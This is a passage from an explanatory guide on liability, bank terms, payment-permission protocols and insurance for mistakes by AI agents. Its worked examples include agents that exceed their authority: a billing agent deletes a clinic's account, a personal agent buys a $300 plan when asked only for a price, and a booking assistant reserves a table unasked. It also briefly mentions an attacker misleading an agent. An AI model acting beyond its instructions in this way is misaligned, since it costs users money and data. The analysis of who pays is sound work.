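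The outcome of a negligence claim could depend on the company's own records. The earlier ban on the agent deleting accounts shows that the company took the risk seriously, but also that it knew a deletion could be disastrous. Its lawyers would therefore have trouble explaining why an engineer was able to restore the agent's access with an old password without anyone noticing.

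## How contracts, payment rules and insurance move the loss

The Irish clinic lost $2,000 when the billing agent deleted its account. It has a good claim for breach of contract, but it may not recover the whole amount even if it wins. Suppose its contract limits the scheduling company's liability to the fees the clinic paid in the previous 12 months. The clinic pays $60 a month for each of two workspaces, or $1,440 a year, so it would bear the other $560 unless a court refused to enforce the limit.

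The company may not bear the whole $1,440 either. Its model supplier might owe it a share, and its insurer might pay whatever exceeds the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first. Whoever is legally responsible must compensate the clinic, but other contracts determine who ultimately bears the loss.

### Following a mistaken $300 payment

Customers also use agents. Suppose the volunteer who runs a youth football club asks her personal AI agent what the scheduling software would cost. She lets the agent pay household bills, so it has her bank login. It buys a plan with five workspaces for $300, using her personal account.

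Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a similar real case. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

| Who might bear the $300 | Why the loss could land there | What could move it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The money has left her account | A refund, or a promise from the agent's provider |
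| Her bank | Banks must refund unauthorised transfers from personal accounts | Terms and a legal exception that treat the agent's payment as hers |
| The scheduling company, as merchant | Its refund policy, or a card issuer that reverses the payment | Sales terms that rule out refunds, or proof that she agreed to buy |
| The agent's provider | A promise to pay for its agent's mistakes, or a successful legal claim | Terms that put the risk on the user or cap what she can recover |
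| An insurer | It covers whichever company has to pay | The deductible or an exclusion |

She would probably ask the scheduling company for a refund first. If nobody has used the five workspaces, refunding her would cost the company little beyond the revenue from a sale it should not have made. If the company refuses, she can ask her bank, which may say that she authorised the payment by giving the agent her login.

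Her last resort is the agent's provider, whose terms may leave her with the loss. Robinhood, an investment app, lets customers connect agents to a separate account with an off button and hard spending limits, which reduce the loss. But according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood's terms make the customer assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

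Insurance won't cover a single $300 mistake, because the deductible is almost certainly larger. It could help if the same fault affected 2,000 customers and the provider had to refund each of them $300, or $600,000 in total. With a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit on AI errors, the insurer would pay $250,000 and the provider would pay the remaining $350,000.

### Why US banks shut out their customers' agents

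In autumn 2026, several big US banks considered who pays for such mistakes. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September. Within one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. The firms still let authorised services read balances.

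CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that major banks were detecting AI agents inside customers' accounts. Many customers had given an agent their password, which breaks the banks' terms. Vogel quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that these cases were "in no way cyberattacks".

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports the banks' reasons. Before lifting its restrictions, Bank of America wants to establish who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises. It also believes a person should approve money leaving an account, and worries about customers being unable to trace funds an agent has moved. JPMorgan cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

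The doubt about authorisation is real. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In the football example, the bank sees a valid login and a $300 payment, but not the customer's message asking only for a price.

The banks also have a financial interest in keeping agents out. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash.

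A bank can have both a sound security reason and a profitable one, keeping deposits, for barring outside AI agents from moving money. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. If outside agents that meet reasonable conditions still can't move money once those rules are finished, the bank's wish to keep deposits will be a more likely explanation than security.

### What the November terms put on customers

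In November, Citi added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement. The section cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, and she is responsible for its misreadings, unintended actions and overreach. If the login then leaks, Citi also treats anything another person or agent does with it as authorised.

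Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, a transfer made by a customer's agent counts as the customer's own even if it conflicts with the prompts she gave the agent, and Citi has no obligation to investigate. The football volunteer could show the bank her whole conversation with the agent, but under these terms the transfer would still count as hers.

Citi defines an agent so broadly that the term includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" on a customer's behalf, which, read literally, could cover an ordinary budgeting app. The section exempts tools that Citi provides, so a customer takes on these risks only when she chooses another provider's tool.

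Citi wasn't the only bank to change its terms. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* ("Citibank customers responsible even if an AI agent is hacked"), also names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens, and says Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported on the bank's updated agreement the same day.

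According to Albu, regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions. But *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining the banks' liability terms. A day later, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the state was considering whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Regulators can consistently approve of the restrictions and question the terms, because keeping agents out prevents losses, while the terms only determine who pays for them.

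The banks reasonably argue that the customer chose the agent and can take away its access. But she can't inspect how it works, and she sees only her own account. A bank can notice that the same agent has made the same strange payment from 500 accounts, and it has less reason to look if customers bear every loss. Before the dispute began, the consumer group NCLC (2026) argued in a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that existing protections must apply to AI in finance.

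### Whether terms can override the law on unauthorised transfers

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, depending on how quickly she reports the problem. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or login, she loses at most $50, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains. The limit rises to $500 if she takes longer, and it can disappear for later transfers if she leaves an unauthorised transfer on her bank statement unreported for more than 60 days.

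These limits don't help her if the transfer was authorised. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an earlier version of the rule, defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to her. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her "access device", such as a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer. The exclusion ends once she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

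The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers it largely settled that a customer who hands her login to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, even if an agent goes beyond what she intended. Goodwin makes exceptions if she had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments or if the bank had broken its own security procedures. It expects the harder disputes to be between customers and the platforms that run their agents. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group, is more cautious, saying in its white paper that the customer "may be liable".

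A bank lawyer warns that banks may end up bearing the cost of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E can make them pay for unauthorised transactions (Dickinson Bradshaw, 2026).

Part of the uncertainty comes from the rule's official commentary, which was written with relatives and co-workers in mind. Under it, a consumer is fully liable if she gives someone an access device and authority to make transfers, and that person exceeds the authority. The football volunteer gave her agent both, since it already paid bills. A customer who gave an agent her login only to track her spending could argue that she never authorized it to make transfers. Lawyers could also argue over whether software counts as a "person", although the company that runs it does.

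A contract can add to a consumer's rights under the Act but can't take them away. So Citi's terms probably change little when an agent overreaches, because the law already leaves most of that loss with the customer, but they are harder to defend in other cases.

| Who makes the $300 transfer | Under Citi's terms | Under Regulation E, for a personal account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after she lets it pay bills | Authorised | Probably authorised, even if it exceeds her instructions |
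| The agent, after she tells the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The section on agents makes no exception | Unauthorised |
| A thief who steals her login from the agent's provider | Authorised | Probably unauthorised, because she never gave the thief access |

Citi makes the customer responsible for errors and overreach "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence about leaked logins lacks that qualification, but the Act would still apply. Citi's refusal to investigate also can't remove a bank's duty under Regulation E to look into an error that a consumer reports in time.

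The contract matters much more outside personal accounts. Regulation E doesn't protect the clinic's business account, and it excludes most wire transfers. A bank can often refuse to refund those payments if it acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. Credit card law separately limits liability for unauthorised payments to $50, but it also treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it appeared to have permission. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect payments by AI agents to test consumer protection law in court.

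### How a payment can carry proof of permission

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the bank and the merchant could see a record of what the customer had agreed to. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide one. According to State of AI, the protocol has more than 60 partners, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

AP2 launched with signed digital records called mandates. If the customer is present, she approves a cart mandate that fixes the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. The signature lets others check that she approved the record and that nobody has altered it since.

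The football volunteer asked only for a price, so she would have signed neither mandate, and a merchant that required one would have refused the $300 payment. If she had signed a mandate allowing up to $300 for scheduling software, the payment would have been within her limits. She could then complain that the agent chose badly, but not that it lacked permission.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the user understood what she signed. An agent might turn "see what this costs" into permission to spend $300, then show her a screen that she approves without reading. The mandate should state the purchase and the spending limit in plain words, and the provider should keep her original request with it.

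AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute, but the card network's rules still determine who wins. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, notes that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for purchases by agents. The volunteer would have to use the ordinary categories, which fit her complaint badly because nobody stole her card and the software arrived as described.

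American Express has promised customers more protection than Robinhood, whose terms make the customer responsible for the agent's mistakes. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, its system for agents ties transactions to verified user intent, and the company is introducing Agent Purchase Protection to extend its safeguards to agents' purchases. A card company has a commercial reason to be generous, because people who fear losing money won't let an agent use their cards.

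On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules for consumer contracts that AI agents make. The proposal is part of the Digital Fairness Act and isn't yet law. According to Chargeflow's summary, it would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The billing team also needs proof of permission for its own payments. If its agent refunds a customer $300 by mistake and then charges her card again without asking, she may dispute the new charge. An employee should first explain the mistake and get her agreement.

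### What a supplier's contract gives back

When the scheduling company has to pay for its agent's mistake, it may try to recover the money from its model supplier. The contract between them usually contains a liability cap, which limits how much one side can recover from the other. It may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or legal claims.

In 2025, Anthropic's standard commercial terms limited each side's liability in most cases to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms used the same period. Suppose the scheduling company pays its supplier $1,000 a month, so the supplier's liability is capped at $12,000. If a fault causes the agent to issue $60,000 in wrong refunds overnight, as in the earlier example, the company bears at least $48,000 of the loss even if it can prove the supplier was to blame. The agent's hourly refund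 cap protects the company far better than the contract does, because it would limit the loss to $6,000.

The indemnity probably wouldn't help either. Anthropic's indemnity covered claims that paid use of its services or their output infringed someone's intellectual property, and a customer's complaint about a wrong refund or a deleted account is a different kind of claim. Anthropic's customers also had to indemnify Anthropic against some claims arising from their own data or from prohibited uses.

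The same terms made customers responsible for checking whether output suited their purpose and for deciding whether a person should review it. Anthropic's usage policy also required a qualified professional to review certain output in fields such as legal and medical advice before consumers relied on it. A small software refund falls outside those fields. But if the company skips a review its contract requires, it may lose its claim against the supplier and owe the supplier money instead.

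Some liability limits leave customers almost nothing to recover. Citi's agreement for its online service excludes direct and indirect damages for many losses from using the service, unless the bank was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The customer's remedy is a replacement for any defective software that Citi supplied. Exceptions include transfers that Citi fails to complete on time or in the right amount. A court may also refuse to enforce such a limit against a consumer.

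Standard terms are often hard for a small company to change, but it can at least check what they omit. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis with senior executives who develop and deploy agents. The mock company's vendor contracts did not specify who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. The billing team could ask for prompt notice of incidents, access to the supplier's logs, and a higher cap on what the supplier pays for losses caused by a breach of its own security duties. The first two cost the supplier little and may be easier to get.

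### What insurance covers

A company's ordinary policies may cover some of an agent's mistakes, depending on the kind of loss.

| Loss | Policy that might pay | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 in wrong refunds | Possibly none | The company gave away its own money, and liability policies cover claims by other people |
| The clinic's $2,000 claim | Professional liability, which covers mistakes in a service | The deductible may exceed the claim |
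| Claims from hundreds of clinics after one fault | Professional liability | An AI exclusion or the policy's limit |
| Restoring records after an attacker misleads the agent | Cyber insurance | The policy may require someone to have broken into a system, when the attacker only sent a message |
| An injured patient's claim | General liability, which covers injury and property damage | An exclusion for AI or for professional services |

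Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Because insurers choose whether to add such wording, the team has to check its own policy now and at each renewal.

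Other companies sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Suppose an assessor finds that the billing agent handles 98% of refunds correctly, but the rate later falls to 90%. Such a policy might cover the losses from the decline. It wouldn't cover the 2% of mistakes the company expected from the start, which are a cost of running the agent.

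Insurers want evidence about the agent before they take on the risk. Armilla assesses the system first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also new in 2025, links its cover to an audit against its own standard, which includes restrictions on unsafe tool calls and tests of how well the agent withstands attacks. The billing team already has much of what an insurer would want, such as its refund caps, narrow credentials, backups, logs and results from planted mistakes.

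What the company tells its insurer has to stay true. If the company states on its application that an employee approves every refund, and later moves the agent to a stage where it issues refunds without approval, the insurer may refuse a claim. The finance director should therefore tell the insurer before approving that stage.

Late discovery can cause another gap, because professional liability policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's record of 59 agent incidents, in which the median incident took 70 days to discover. If an agent makes a mistake in November and the customer complains in January, a policy renewed on 1 January with a new AI exclusion may not pay. The company can ask the insurer to keep covering mistakes made before the renewal.

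### Questions to settle before launch

The support manager, the finance director and a lawyer can answer these together, using the actual contracts:

1. **Will the company refund a purchase that a customer's agent made by mistake?** It could do so automatically for 14 days if nobody has used the workspaces.
2. **What proof of permission will it accept from an outside agent?** A message saying "my user agreed" isn't enough for a cancellation or a large purchase.
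3. **How much can a customer recover if the agent destroys her data?** If the answer is a year's fees, someone should compare that with what a clinic would lose.
4. **How much can the company recover from its suppliers after the worst night it can imagine?** The rest has to come from its own money or an insurer.
5. **Where has it promised that a person will review something?** The promise may be in a supplier's policy, an insurance application or a customer's contract, and it has to survive each change in the agent's freedom.
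6. **Which policy covers each kind of loss?** The company should describe two or three specific accidents to the insurer and get the answers in writing.
7. **Who has to keep and hand over the logs?** The company's own records won't show what happened inside a supplier's system.
8. **Who pays the customer while the companies argue?** For a $300 mistake, the scheduling company can refund her within a day and pursue the agent's provider afterwards, if the money is worth the trouble.
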